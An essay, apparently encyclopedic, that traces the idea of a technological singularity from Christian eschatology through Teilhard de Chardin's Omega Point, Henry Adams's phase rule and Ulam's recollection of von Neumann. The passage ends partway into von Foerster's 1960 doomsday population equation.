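# The technological singularity as an end of the world: from Christian eschatology to futurism

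## The last things in theology, and what a singularity is

The technological singularity is a predicted time when greater-than-human intelligence, or technical progress beyond anyone's control, ends human affairs as we know them. Eschatology is the part of theology about the last things: death, resurrection, judgement, and the end or renewal of the world. For about a century, people writing about technology have drawn on eschatology. Most were mathematicians, engineers and novelists, though one was a Jesuit priest, and not all of them welcomed the comparison. Whether the singularity is Christian teaching without God, or only superficially resembles it, depends a good deal on what Christians taught and on what a singularity is.

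### The last things

The Greek adjective *eschatos* means "last". Its neuter singular, *eschaton*, means "the last thing", and the plural, *eschata*, "the last things". Christians had preached about the last things for sixteen centuries before there was a noun for the subject. In 1677 the Lutheran theologian Abraham Calov titled the twelfth and final section of his *Systema locorum theologicorum* *Eschatologia sacra*. He probably coined the word *eschatologia*, and he hardly explained it. The section covers death and the state after death, the resurrection of the dead, the last judgement, the consummation of the world, hell and everlasting death, and everlasting life. A shorter traditional list, the "four last things", consists of death, judgement, heaven and hell.

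The word "eschatology" entered English late. Shapiro (2013), in *Antedating of "Eschatology"*, found it in the *Missionary Herald* for October 1838, as the heading of a note saying that a figure called Hakem will return in human form at the judgement and give everyone what they deserve. The belief is not Christian; Hakem is presumably al-Hakim, the caliph whom the Druze revere. The earliest example in the *Oxford English Dictionary* had been from an 1845 book on the resurrection by George Bush, an American biblical scholar. Merriam-Webster also dates the first known use to 1838.

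Werblowsky (1987), in *Eschatology*, separates individual eschatology, which is about what happens to a person after death, from cosmic eschatology, which is about what happens to the world. In Christian teaching the two meet at the parousia, a Greek word for presence or arrival that Christians use for the return of Christ at the end of history. In his first letter to the Thessalonians, Paul writes that Christ will come down from heaven at the sound of a trumpet, the Christian dead will rise, and the living will go up with them into the clouds. He tells the Corinthians that those still alive will change in the twinkling of an eye, without having to die first. Resurrection in this sense means new, imperishable life for the dead, rather than the survival of a soul by itself. At the judgement that follows, each person answers for what he or she has done.

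Not every biblical writer expected the end to arrive in this way. *The Understanding of History from the Standpoint of Eschatology*, from the Scottish Gifford Lectures on religion and philosophy, traces a change of mind within Judaism. The older prophets expected God to judge Israel or its enemies within history, and his promises depended on the people's obedience. Some rabbis continued to think this way, holding that God would bring salvation if the people kept the sabbath strictly just twice. Apocalyptic writers, by contrast, believed that the present order would soon end suddenly, at a time God had already fixed, and that another would replace it. In their scheme, "The end is not the completion of history but its breaking-off", and nothing that people build carries over. Such an end is transcendent because its cause lies beyond history and nature, whereas an immanent end would grow out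 of processes already at work within them.

The word "end" is also ambiguous, and the Gifford Lectures' *Eschatology* separates its two meanings with two Greek nouns. *Eschaton* strictly means whatever comes last in time, while *telos* means a purpose achieved. The Hebrew writers expected the last event to fulfil what God wanted, so they had no need to choose between the two. But an eschaton can happen without a telos, as it would if a planet's ageing sun sterilised it.

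### Rescue or improvement

The Book of Revelation adds a period that Paul's letters do not describe. In its twentieth chapter, an angel binds Satan for a thousand years, the millennium, while the martyrs reign with Christ. A last revolt follows, then the general resurrection and the judgement, and finally a new heaven and a new earth. Millenarian belief, in the broad sense, is the expectation of a perfected age on earth. Christians disagree about whether Christ returns before or after the millennium, and their attitude to history depends on the answer.

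Premillennialists place Christ's return before the thousand years. They typically expect the world to get worse until a catastrophe, when Christ comes back, rescues his own people and sets up the good age himself. Postmillennialists place the return after the thousand years. They expect the good age to arrive gradually as the gospel spreads, and in many versions as schools, reforms and peace spread with it, so that Christ returns to a world already largely in order. Human work therefore helps to bring about the millennium in the postmillennial view, but mostly does not in the premillennial one. Amillennialists read the thousand years as a symbol rather than a future period.

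The labels came later than the beliefs. According to The Gospel Coalition's *Where Did The Term 'Post-Millennial' Come From?*, an 1828 book used the term "premillennian" for the second advent, and one of the earliest appearances of "post-millennial" is in an 1830 book review by the same George Bush. Bush thought the millennium had already happened. Before these labels appeared, opinions were looser, and calling an eighteenth-century preacher such as Jonathan Edwards a postmillennialist is a bit misleading, even where he leaned that way.

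Premillennial belief also produced the best-known failed date. William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from biblical prophecy that Christ would return in 1843 or 1844. His followers broke up after the failure, which became known as the Great Disappointment, but premillennialism easily survived. John Nelson Darby and the Plymouth Brethren were spreading their own version in Britain in the same decades, and with the Scofield Reference Bible of 1909 it was on its way to becoming the most influential scheme of the last things in America. Postmillennialists run less risk of an embarrassment like Miller's because they expect slow improvement rather than a single event that can be dated.

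The Gifford Lectures text that distinguishes *eschaton* from *telos* finds biblical support both for a universe perfected in space and time and for a final cataclysm with a rescue from the wreckage. Quoting the Bible therefore cannot settle the dispute between the two views. Writers on technology have since produced close copies of both, usually without the theological names.

### An end that has already arrived

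Premillennialists and postmillennialists both look forward to the return of Christ, but the New Testament poses a problem for this hope. In the Gospel of Mark, Jesus tells the people around him that some of them will live to see the kingdom of God come with power. They died, and on the ordinary reading the kingdom had not come. Albert Schweitzer argued in the early twentieth century that Jesus's expectation of an imminent end explains everything he did in public. If so, as the German scholar Martin Dibelius put it, a "monstrous illusion" seems to lie at the bottom of the whole mission.

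C. H. Dodd, a British New Testament scholar, argued in *The Parables of the Kingdom* (1935) that Jesus had announced that God's kingdom was already present in his own work, rather than forecasting a catastrophe and getting the date wrong. *Dislocating the Eschaton?* (Burley, 2016) sets out Dodd's position and the objections to it. "The eschaton has moved from the future to the present", Dodd wrote, and he called this view realized eschatology. He reinterpreted the parables to fit it. The parable of the servants who must stay awake for their master is usually taken as a warning about the second coming, but Dodd thought it referred to the crisis that Jesus and his followers were about to face in their clash with the authorities.

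Dodd also argued from what the first Christians preached. In *The Primitive Preaching*, one of the three lectures from 1935 that make up *The Apostolic Preaching and Its Developments*, he reconstructed their message from Paul's letters and the speeches in the Acts of the Apostles. By his dating, Paul had learned the essentials no more than about seven years after the crucifixion. The core of the message was that the prophecies had come true and the new age had begun with the death and resurrection of Jesus. Only one passage in Peter's first four speeches in Acts mentions a return. Dodd therefore concluded that "the great divine event, the eschaton, has already entered history". He thought Christians at first experienced the resurrection, exaltation and return as a single event that was nearly over. In his account, when three or four years passed and the Lord did not come, they began to think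 of it as two events, one past and one future.

Burley sorts the objections into four kinds. The first concerns Greek, since the phrase in Mark that Dodd took to mean the kingdom *has come* may only mean that it is near. In the second, David Aune argues that a purely present eschatology is historically impossible, because every early Christian eschatology mixed present and future. The third is A. W. Argyle's objection to the definition, that "the present and the past are before the end of history" and so cannot be the end of it. The fourth is the complaint that theologians were using "eschatology" so loosely that it could mean almost anything.

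Burley replies to Argyle that an eschaton can be final in importance without being last in time, which is fair if one keeps *telos* in mind. His reply to Aune is weaker. He says that Dodd was partly recommending a way to believe, and that a survey of what most Christians have believed cannot refute a recommendation. That is true, but Dodd was also making a historical claim, and on that claim Aune seems to have the stronger case. Dodd's own outline of Paul's preaching ends with Christ coming again as judge and saviour. Bruce (1958), in *Eschatology*, points out that by 1951 Dodd appeared to allow for some final meeting with God in Christ after history ends.

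Bruce preferred a view that keeps both halves. He borrowed the theologian Oscar Cullmann's comparison with the Second World War, in which D-Day made the outcome certain although V-Day was still to come. On this view, the death and resurrection of Christ are D-Day and the parousia is V-Day, and the exact date of the parousia matters rather little. The Reformed theologian Geerhardus Vos had published a similar idea well before Dodd. He wrote in 1912 that for Paul the general resurrection had started with Christ's own, so that "an integral piece of 'the last things' has become an accomplished fact". In *The Eschatological Aspect of the Pauline Conception of the Spirit*, Vos added that the early Christians' sense of closeness to the world to come was at least partly the cause of their expecting it soon, rather than the result. They lived so much in the thought of it that they could hardly help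 expecting it soon.

Dictionary.com's entry *eschaton* credits Dodd with coining the English noun in 1935. He used it for a climax that had already come, so the word may not mean a future catastrophe in the work of the political writers and novelists who borrowed it from the 1950s onwards.

### Three singularities

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula stops giving a finite, well-behaved value. The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a simple example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the expression 1/(1 − *t*). As *t* rises towards 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the fraction grows without limit. At *t* = 1, the expression has no value. If *t* stands for time, the formula has a finite-time singularity, a definite date at which it reaches infinity.

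The centre of a black hole is a singularity in a related sense. In Einstein's equations for gravity, density and the curvature of space and time become infinite there. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory has failed, not that anything is really infinite. In the simplest kind of black hole, one that does not rotate, the singularity is more like a moment in time than a place. It lies in the future of anyone who falls in, so they cannot steer round it, and in a hole with the mass of the sun they would reach it within about fifteen millionths of a second. The view into a black hole is blocked by its event horizon, the surface from inside which no light gets out, which is some way from the singularity. An astronaut falling into a large enough hole would cross the horizon without noticing anything. People often say that nobody can see past the technological singularity, as nobody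 can see into a black hole, but that comparison describes the horizon rather than the singularity.

The technological singularity is the most loosely defined of the three. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical change, to mean a point past which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Later definitions usually involve machines that design better machines. Walsh defines it as the moment when people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon far exceeds ours. He notes that this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, because exponential growth does not have one.

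The difference is easiest to see in numbers. Both of the formulas below start at 1.

| Time *t* | Exponential growth, 2^*t* | Hyperbolic growth, 1/(1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.414 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.866 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.986 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value |
| 10 | 1,024 | −0.11 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | −0.01 |

The exponential column doubles once per unit of time, so it grows very large but is finite at every time. The hyperbolic column doubles by *t* = 1/2, again by 3/4, and again by 7/8, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These intervals, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings occur before *t* = 1. After that, the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a quantity of computing power.

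The two curves differ in how the speed of growth depends on size. In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the size, so doubling the size doubles the speed, while in the hyperbolic example it is proportional to the square of the size, so doubling the size quadruples the speed. Any power even slightly greater than 1 makes the size become infinite at a finite date. If the size *x* starts at 1 and grows at a speed of *k* times *x* to the power 1 + *e*, where *k* and *e* are positive constants, it becomes infinite after a time of 1/(*ke*). When *e* is zero, growth is exponential and there is no such date. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population is hyperbolic.

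No real population becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve that fits the past well is best read as a warning that something has to change before the date when the formula reaches infinity. An exponential curve has no such date. To get one, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and find when the curve crosses it; a different threshold gives a different date. Walsh notes that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same amount. The line has no bend where growth suddenly takes off. A hyperbola still curves upwards on that scale, which gives a rough way to tell the two apart in real data.

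Self-improvement does not guarantee either curve. Walsh describes a machine that improves itself forever, but each improvement is half the size of the last, so it never exceeds twice its original intelligence. The sum is the same 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... as before, but here the terms are gains in intelligence rather than waiting times.

Four questions help to compare any version of the singularity with the older teaching. The first is what ends, which could be the physical universe, the human species, or only the period in which nothing was more intelligent than people. The second is what causes the end. For the apocalyptic writers it was God acting from outside, while a growth curve, if it causes anything, works from within. The third is who is saved and who is lost. Paul had the dead rise as well as the living, and all of them face judgement, whereas a prediction about machines may not include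 the dead or take account of what anybody deserves. The fourth is whether the end has a date and, if so, whether the date came from a formula or from a threshold that somebody picked. Miller gave a date, the rabbis made it depend on how people behaved, and Cullmann thought it hardly mattered.

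## Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point, 1924–1955

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, wanted an account of the end of the world that he could believe both as a priest and as a scientist. He thought that evolution was drawing human minds together towards a single centre, which he named Omega and identified with Christ. He believed Christ would return when people had come together closely enough. Later writers on technology mostly borrowed the idea that people were coming together, which Teilhard described in terms of population, machines and radio, and left out the return of Christ.

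His superiors distrusted the project early on. In the mid-1920s, after a note of his on original sin reached Rome, they ended his teaching at the Catholic Institute in Paris. He spent most of the next twenty years in China, where he worked at Zhoukoudian, the site of the Peking Man fossils. Between 1938 and 1940 he wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, which Rome would not let him publish. He moved to New York in 1951 and died there on Easter Sunday 1955. The book came out in French the same year and in English in 1959, with an introduction by the biologist Julian Huxley. It sold very well in France. Towers, in *Teilhard de Chardin*, doubted that the English press had ever praised a Catholic priest's book so highly.

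Teilhard's clearest statement of the mechanism, *The Formation of the Noosphere*, appeared in a Louvain journal in January 1947. A fellow Jesuit, Pierre Charles, added a note assuring readers that the essay did not replace the theological account of human destiny. The publisher of Teilhard's collected essays, *The Future of Mankind* (1959), therefore slightly exaggerates when it says in its summary that the Church prevented him from publishing his work while he was alive.

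### From branching to convergence

Teilhard's argument begins with the rule that the more parts a thing has, and the better organised they are, the more conscious it is. He applied this rule to all matter, so that even a molecule has a faint trace of mind. Since evolution has produced increasingly complex creatures, on this view it has also produced increasing consciousness, and he expected this to continue.

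For most of its history, life also kept branching, and each branch specialised in ways that limited what it could do. An animal whose paws have turned into shovels, for example, can do little with them except dig. Teilhard thought human beings had escaped this pattern because they can reflect, meaning that they are aware of their own knowledge. He believed this allows them to plan, explain themselves and join forces with others, so that lines that would once have drifted apart begin to converge.

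Teilhard's evidence was that people keep their tools and most of their inheritance outside their bodies. A newborn baby is as helpless as one born a hundred thousand years ago, but it will learn what earlier generations knew through schools, libraries and laws. A person can put down a shovel and pick up a pen, and what one person invents soon belongs to everybody. This is the most solid part of his case. Cultures can exchange words and tools at any time, whereas species that have been apart for long enough cannot merge again, and this difference can be explained without a hidden force.

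The shape of the earth also matters, because a growing population could keep spreading out on an endless plain but not on a globe with a limited surface. By the twentieth century people had mapped its last unexplored regions, while each person's movements, information and influence increasingly extended over the whole of it. People therefore press on one another more every year, whether they like it or not. Teilhard called this stage planetisation.

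The noosphere, from the Greek *noos*, "mind", forms under this pressure. Teilhard used "biosphere", an older word, for the layer of living matter around the earth, and "noosphere" for a further layer of linked human thought above it. He claimed to have coined "noosphere", which he began using in Paris in the 1920s. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy and the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, with whom he was in touch at the time, also used the word, and it is not certain which of the three used it first.

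Teilhard traced how humanity gathered from scattered hunters into farming settlements, about fifteen thousand years ago, and then into the first civilisations and the empires. By 1947 he saw only two great blocs left, presumably the American and the Soviet, and thought they would inevitably merge one way or another. The Soviet bloc has since broken up, and the world now has far more states than it had in 1947.

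Teilhard reasoned that anything that keeps converging must reach a limit: "Every cone has an apex." At the apex, humanity as a whole would reflect on itself from a single centre, as the first human being had done alone. He thought this might take several million more years. The argument is weak because a cone has an apex by definition, and he assumes that history has that shape when he needs to show it. A curve such as 1/*t* gets closer to zero forever without reaching it. People might also draw together up to a certain distance and stay there, much as they do in cities.

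### Radio, computers and the unemployed

In the same essay Teilhard described the noosphere as a body with organs, and the pages on its brain later earned him a reputation for having foreseen the internet. He wrote that radio and television already linked everyone in a sort of shared consciousness, perhaps a forerunner of telepathy, which he took seriously. He also discussed electronic computers, which could handle hundreds of thousands of signals a second. The US Army had shown its ENIAC computer to the press only eleven months earlier. Computers relieved people of tiring work, but he was more interested in how they sped up thought, and he expected them to revolutionise research. He was impatient with philosophers who dismissed such machines as commercial gadgets for people in a hurry. He believed that all the machines on earth were growing into one mechanism, through which the noosphere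 was developing a brain.

Teilhard conceded that this brain did not yet have a superhuman centre of consciousness, one that related to people as the self relates to the cells of its brain. He could, however, point to collective thinking, which had produced ideas that nobody could have worked out alone, such as those of the atom and of evolution.

Teilhard estimated that machines had put tens of millions of people out of work, which horrified economists. He compared the change to a biological one. People can reason because their digestion runs without supervision, and machines were similarly freeing them from manual labour so that they could use their brains. He thought that forcing the unemployed back into the machine would be "a biological absurdity" and that their energy should go into research. Research had once occupied a few isolated eccentrics but now employed hundreds of thousands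 of people working in teams, and he expected it to become humanity's main business. He wrote that "the Noosphere, in short, is a stupendous thinking machine." He did not explain who would pay the unemployed in the meantime, or whether they would want to do research.

### The end of the world

None of this resembles Paul or the Book of Revelation much. But Teilhard had worked out the ending more than twenty years earlier, in a text he wrote at Tientsin on 25 March 1924, which now closes *The Future of Mankind*.

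In the 1924 text, population growth and shared work press the people of the future into something like a single consciousness. They know how powerful their joined minds are, how large the universe is and how narrow their prison is. Each person then makes a final choice to say yes or no to God. Everyone strains to escape the earth, but they disagree about how. One party wants to master the world more completely. The other trusts Christ's word and waits for the world to die, so that God can absorb them. When creation is as ready for union as it can be, the parousia occurs and Christ appears like a flash of lightning.

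Teilhard kept many of the events in traditional Christian accounts of the end. The final choice largely takes the place of the last judgement, and heaven and hell follow it, since some enter an eternal communion and others a conscious decomposition that never ends. He took his last scene from Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, in which Christ hands everything over and God becomes "all in all". In *The Phenomenon of Man*, the souls of the dead leave the earth one by one and meet at Omega. But no graves open in the 1924 text, where he calls the angels' trumpets a weak symbol. He had little interest in collisions with stars, because they would end only the earth and he wanted to explain the end of the cosmos.

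By the time he wrote the book, he was less sure of the schism and offered two possibilities. In one, science conquers disease and hunger, hatred fades, and the final convergence takes place in peace. In the other, evil grows alongside good until the noosphere splits, and only the part that accepts Omega crosses over. He thought the peaceful ending suited his theory better and the split was closer to traditional apocalyptic thinking. He denied that the peaceful ending had anything in common with the old millenarian dream of an earthly paradise, because humanity would still be under extreme tension. In the older Christian dispute, he is near the postmillennialists, since human work prepares the world before Christ comes. But the last step leaves the earth behind and is as abrupt as anything in the apocalyptic writers.

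In the book, Teilhard grants that comets, microbes, sterility or war could wipe out humanity, but he is sure that it will survive long enough to reach the Omega Point. He reasons that thought has appeared only once on earth and that nothing could replace human beings, so their early death would mean that the universe had aborted itself, which he considered absurd.

### Why nobody could build Omega

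Teilhard's Omega Point already exists, although it might seem to be something that people are making if history converges by itself. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson appears to read it this way. He says that what Teilhard meant by the Omega Point "is achievable in the foreseeable future", a remark quoted in Wikipedia's *The Phenomenon of Man* (2019). Because Omega already exists, what Wilson has in mind can be at most part of it.

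Teilhard gave two reasons why Omega must already exist. The first is that people need love to unite them. Pressure alone cannot do it, and in the late 1930s he could see what it produced without love in the drilled masses of Communism and National Socialism: "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood". He thought that only love joins people without erasing their individuality, and that it dies when its object is impersonal or very far off in time. A centre that will not exist for a million years cannot attract anybody now. The second reason is that whatever people build on earth will vanish with the earth, which Teilhard considered the basic defect of every secular faith in progress. If Omega were only a product of evolution, it would perish when evolution stopped.

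He therefore gave Omega four attributes: autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence. Omega is the last term in the series but also stands outside it, so it is both immanent and transcendent. Dodd, writing in the same decade, placed the decisive event in the past, whereas Teilhard's Omega acts throughout history and draws it towards an end still far ahead. *The Cosmo-Mystic*, an introduction to his thought that draws on his writings from 1917 to 1946, identifies the Omega of evolution with the Christ of revelation.

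Teilhard also insisted that Omega must gather persons themselves. Marxists, as he understood them, offered to preserve a person's ideas, works and example in the memory of humanity, but he called this only the shadow of a person. He thought each person would become more distinct by joining the others, as lovers or the members of a good team do.

Both of his reasons infer what exists from what people need. If nobody would work for a future that ends in nothing, then people need to believe in Omega, but a false belief would do just as well. Teilhard answered this objection in *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, which he wrote a year after the noosphere essay. He argued that evolution has now produced creatures who plan, and that they will stop planning unless something of what they achieve, and of themselves, is permanent. Since they have already begun to plan, the universe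 must meet this condition or else be flawed. But someone who does not already believe that the universe is well made has no reason to rule out such a flaw.

### The scientists' objections

The best-known attack came in 1961, when the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar reviewed Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. Medawar called most of the book nonsense and excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because Teilhard had taken such pains to deceive himself first. *P B Medawar in 1960* (2023), a post on a zoology blog, describes the review as now more famous than the book, and deservedly so.

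Medawar makes some good arguments beneath the insults. Teilhard divided energy into a "tangential" kind, which physicists study, and a "radial" or spiritual kind, which grows with complexity, and then wrote as if the second had the same standing as the first. He claimed that complexity increases in geometrical progression, although it has no single measure that could be multiplied. He concluded that evolution leads towards bigger brains, but only after setting aside plants, which have none, and passing awkwardly over insects. Medawar was prepared to read radial energy as information in the engineers' sense, but he did not accept the step from information to consciousness.

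He also denied that genetic evolution and cultural change are a single continuous process. This is the most damaging objection to the forecast, because if the two are separate, a trend in fossil skulls is not evidence of where society is going.

Teilhard's defenders did not always answer these points. According to a review of *Teilhard de Chardin Scientist and Seer*, the theologian Charles Raven treated most of Teilhard's critics gently in that book but took deep offence at Medawar, probably because Medawar refused to take Teilhard seriously as a thinker. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was politer than Medawar. In a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he observed that people with opposite views on human origins could read Teilhard's book with equal enthusiasm, and concluded that it pointed to the problems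 and left them unsolved.

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who knew Teilhard well, disagreed with him about the fossil record. Teilhard used the term "orthogenesis" for evolution along prescribed lines. Simpson had shown in the 1940s that the ancestry of the horse, the textbook example of such a line, had many branches that died out, and that natural selection could account for its trends. Most biologists of his generation came to agree with him. In his review of *The Phenomenon of Man*, Simpson judged that its conclusions rested on religious rather than scientific premises.

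In *The Human Rebound*, Teilhard had already conceded that the neo-Darwinians were probably right about life before human beings, which chance and selection might fully explain. He held that purpose became a force in evolution only when people began to invent things deliberately. This concession protects his account of the noosphere, since nobody doubts that people make plans, but it weakens his larger argument more than he admitted. If chance and selection produced everything up to the first human being, that long ascent is no longer evidence that the universe is heading anywhere.

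Simpson and Teilhard also disagreed about politics. Teilhard complained in 1947 that his "brilliant friend" had declared "Everything for the individual!" in an outburst of anti-totalitarian feeling. Teilhard called modern totalitarianism monstrous but also a distortion of something magnificent, and he hoped for a "nobly human form of eugenics". His safeguard was the rule that true union makes people more distinct. The rule is decent, but he relied on planetary pressure to bring about that union, and he dismissed the racism and nationalism of the post-war years as having no scientific importance.

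### Rome's objections

On 30 June 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican department in charge of doctrine, issued a formal warning about Teilhard's works. It said they were full of ambiguities and even serious errors that went against Catholic doctrine, and it told bishops and the heads of seminaries and universities to protect people's minds, especially those of the young, from the works. The warning did not list the errors, but an unsigned article in the Vatican's newspaper gave some, on subjects including creation, sin and the relation between God and the world.

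A censor might worry about the 1924 text because it comes close to saying that God needs the world. Teilhard wrote there that God could do without the world, but that treating it as a mere accessory would make creation incomprehensible. Another suspicion is that he had turned the parousia into a stage of biology. He answered this in a passage that the American philosopher Eric Steinhart (2008) quotes in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, saying that the spark of the parousia can catch only "between Heaven and a Mankind" that has reached collective maturity. This makes human development a condition of Christ's return, not its cause. Steinhart also quotes Teilhard's answer to the charge of pantheism, that people become one with God through love and remain themselves. Three years after the warning, a writer in The Spectator (1965) called his Christ-centred view of the universe "entirely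 orthodox and profoundly Catholic".

Recent popes have been friendlier to Teilhard. In 2009 Benedict XVI praised his "great vision" of a cosmic liturgy in which, as Wikipedia quotes him, "the cosmos becomes a living host". Francis acknowledged Teilhard's contribution in a footnote to his 2015 encyclical on the environment and spoke warmly of him in Mongolia in 2023. Neither pope withdrew the warning, although the Vatican's council for culture asked Francis in 2017 to consider doing so. Catholics have since brought Teilhard into the argument about artificial intelligence. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Delio (2026), in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, summed up the encyclical's advice in the word "remain" and found that answer too small for both the Catholic tradition and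 the moment.

### Was he the first?

Steinhart wrote his paper for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the mind. He argues that Teilhard was "almost surely the first" to discuss technical progress accelerating to a singularity at which human intelligence becomes superintelligence.

Teilhard thought that technical change was speeding up, and he described a loop that could drive it. Complexity gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings use science to increase complexity, and the added complexity makes them more conscious. He compared this to a chain reaction and said that evolution was entering an "explosive" phase. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he suggested that people might one day perfect their own brains, and he had hormones and genes in mind. He also set a limit to prediction, writing in 1947 that at the summit "the compass that has guided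 us runs amok" and the law behind his forecast stops working.

Teilhard does not describe a machine that improves itself. Steinhart writes that Teilhard's machines "begin to operate on themselves", and cites the passage in which they multiply their own growth and form one network around the earth. But in the next sentence of the noosphere essay, Teilhard places the inventive core of that network in the thinking centre of the noosphere, which consists of people. The superhuman being at the end of his account is humanity joined together, not an artificial mind that has overtaken it.

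Some of the resemblance also comes from Steinhart's restating Teilhard in modern terms, which he openly says he does charitably. Wherever Teilhard wrote "consciousness", Steinhart puts "computation". Medawar had allowed a similar substitution for radial energy, and had seen that it gives up the claim about consciousness. Steinhart then turns the noosphere into a planet-wide computer and the resurrection of the body into a program that runs again in a new medium. These ideas come from Steinhart or from later writers such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who took over the name Omega Point. Steinhart places Teilhard's singularity later than the merger of people with machines, at the critical point that Teilhard identified with the parousia, when humanity leaves matter behind.

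The claim that Teilhard was first is also doubtful because others had similar ideas earlier. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving and would succeed human beings as the dominant form of life. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams argued that the accelerating use of energy was carrying human thought towards a sudden change. It seems safe to say, more narrowly, that Teilhard was among the first to combine accelerating technology, a worldwide network and a superhuman outcome in one scheme, and that he was unusual in attaching the parousia to it.

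Teilhard also gave no date within a human lifetime. His only figure, several million years, is a guess not based on a calculation. In his scheme, population and complexity grow geometrically, or nearly so, and a date can't be derived from exponential growth of that kind. In *The Human Rebound* he declined to forecast the stages of unification or how long it would take, and called the attempt "perilous and fruitless".

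## Dating the end from a curve, 1904–1965

Teilhard refused to say when humanity would unite, but the American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918) had already calculated a year in which human thought would reach its limit. Adams had come to think that history needed laws like those of physics, and he looked for them in the amount of energy people used.

In "A Law of Acceleration", the chapter for 1904 in his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*, Adams estimated that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, while engineers had learned to get three or four times as much power from each ton. He expected Americans living in 2000 to control unlimited power and to think in ways that nobody in 1900 could imagine. The mind had adapted to every new force so far, and Adams saw no proof that it would fail this time, "but it would need to jump". He brought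 some religious feeling to the subject. The great electric generators at the Paris exhibition of 1900 had affected him much as he supposed the Cross had affected the first Christians.

A quantity that doubles every ten years never becomes infinite, so the coal figures gave Adams no date. He got one in a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which his brother Brooks published after Adams's death. The title refers to the physicist Willard Gibbs's rule for how many forms of a substance, such as ice, water and steam, can coexist under given conditions. Adams treated thought as a substance that passes through phases. In his scheme, a very long religious phase gave way to a mechanical one around 1600, followed by an electric phase and then an "ethereal" phase of something like pure thought.

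Gibbs's rule doesn't involve time, so Adams added his own assumption that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the previous one. He tried two dates for the end of the mechanical phase.

| Phase | Mechanical phase ends in 1900 | Mechanical phase ends in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, from 1600 | 300 years | 400 years |
| Electric | √300, about 17 years, to 1917 | √400, or 20 years, to 2020 |
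| Ethereal | √17, about 4 years, to 1921 | √20, about 4½ years, to about 2025 |

The ethereal phase would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921 in the first case and in about 2025 in the second.

This rule's results depend on the unit of time, because it takes the square root of a duration, and better data could not fix that. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. Someone counting in months would therefore end the electric phase in 1905 and the ethereal phase later the same year, well before Adams wrote the essay. Someone counting in decades would end the ethereal phase in 1978. A real law gives the same answer in any unit. Because this rule can produce almost any year with a free choice of unit, it gains no support from the fact that its 2025 date falls in the middle of the AI boom.

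The rule does not lead to an end, either. If further phases followed the ethereal one, they would last about 2 years, then 1.4, then 1.2, approaching one year but never falling below it. The series would therefore run forever, unlike the waiting times of a hyperbola, which shrink fast enough to add up to a definite date. Adams presumably stopped at the ethereal phase because he could think of nothing beyond pure thought.

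### Von Neumann's remark

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, died in February 1957. The next year his friend Stanislaw Ulam published a long tribute to him in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation they had about accelerating technical change and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

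Writers on the singularity usually start its history here, although Ulam gives no date, cause or rate of growth and does not mention intelligent machines. He also does not say whether people would be better or worse off afterwards. It is unclear whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or his own.

"Essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics. At an ordinary singularity like the one in 1/(1 − *t*), the values grow without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, over and over again. Read strictly, the phrase describes something wildly unpredictable rather than infinitely large. But Ulam was writing a memorial and may have meant only "fundamental".

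In "Can We Survive Technology?", published in *Fortune* in 1955, von Neumann argued that the reach of technology had grown until the earth was too small for it. Nuclear weapons were one example, and deliberate control of the climate would be another. Teilhard had welcomed the limited surface of the globe because it pressed people together, while von Neumann thought it left them no room for mistakes. If he had the same worry in mind when he talked to Ulam, the singularity they discussed was a political crisis on a crowded planet and had little to do with artificial intelligence.

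### A population that cooperates

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published the first prediction of the end of the world to be based on an equation and given an error margin. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gives the date in its full title as Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

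They begin with a population in paradise, where food is unlimited and nothing in the environment kills anybody. If *N* is the number of individuals and *a* is the yearly birth rate minus the yearly death rate, the population grows at a speed of

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*

If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as the population rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The population then levels off, as a fruit fly population does in a milk bottle.

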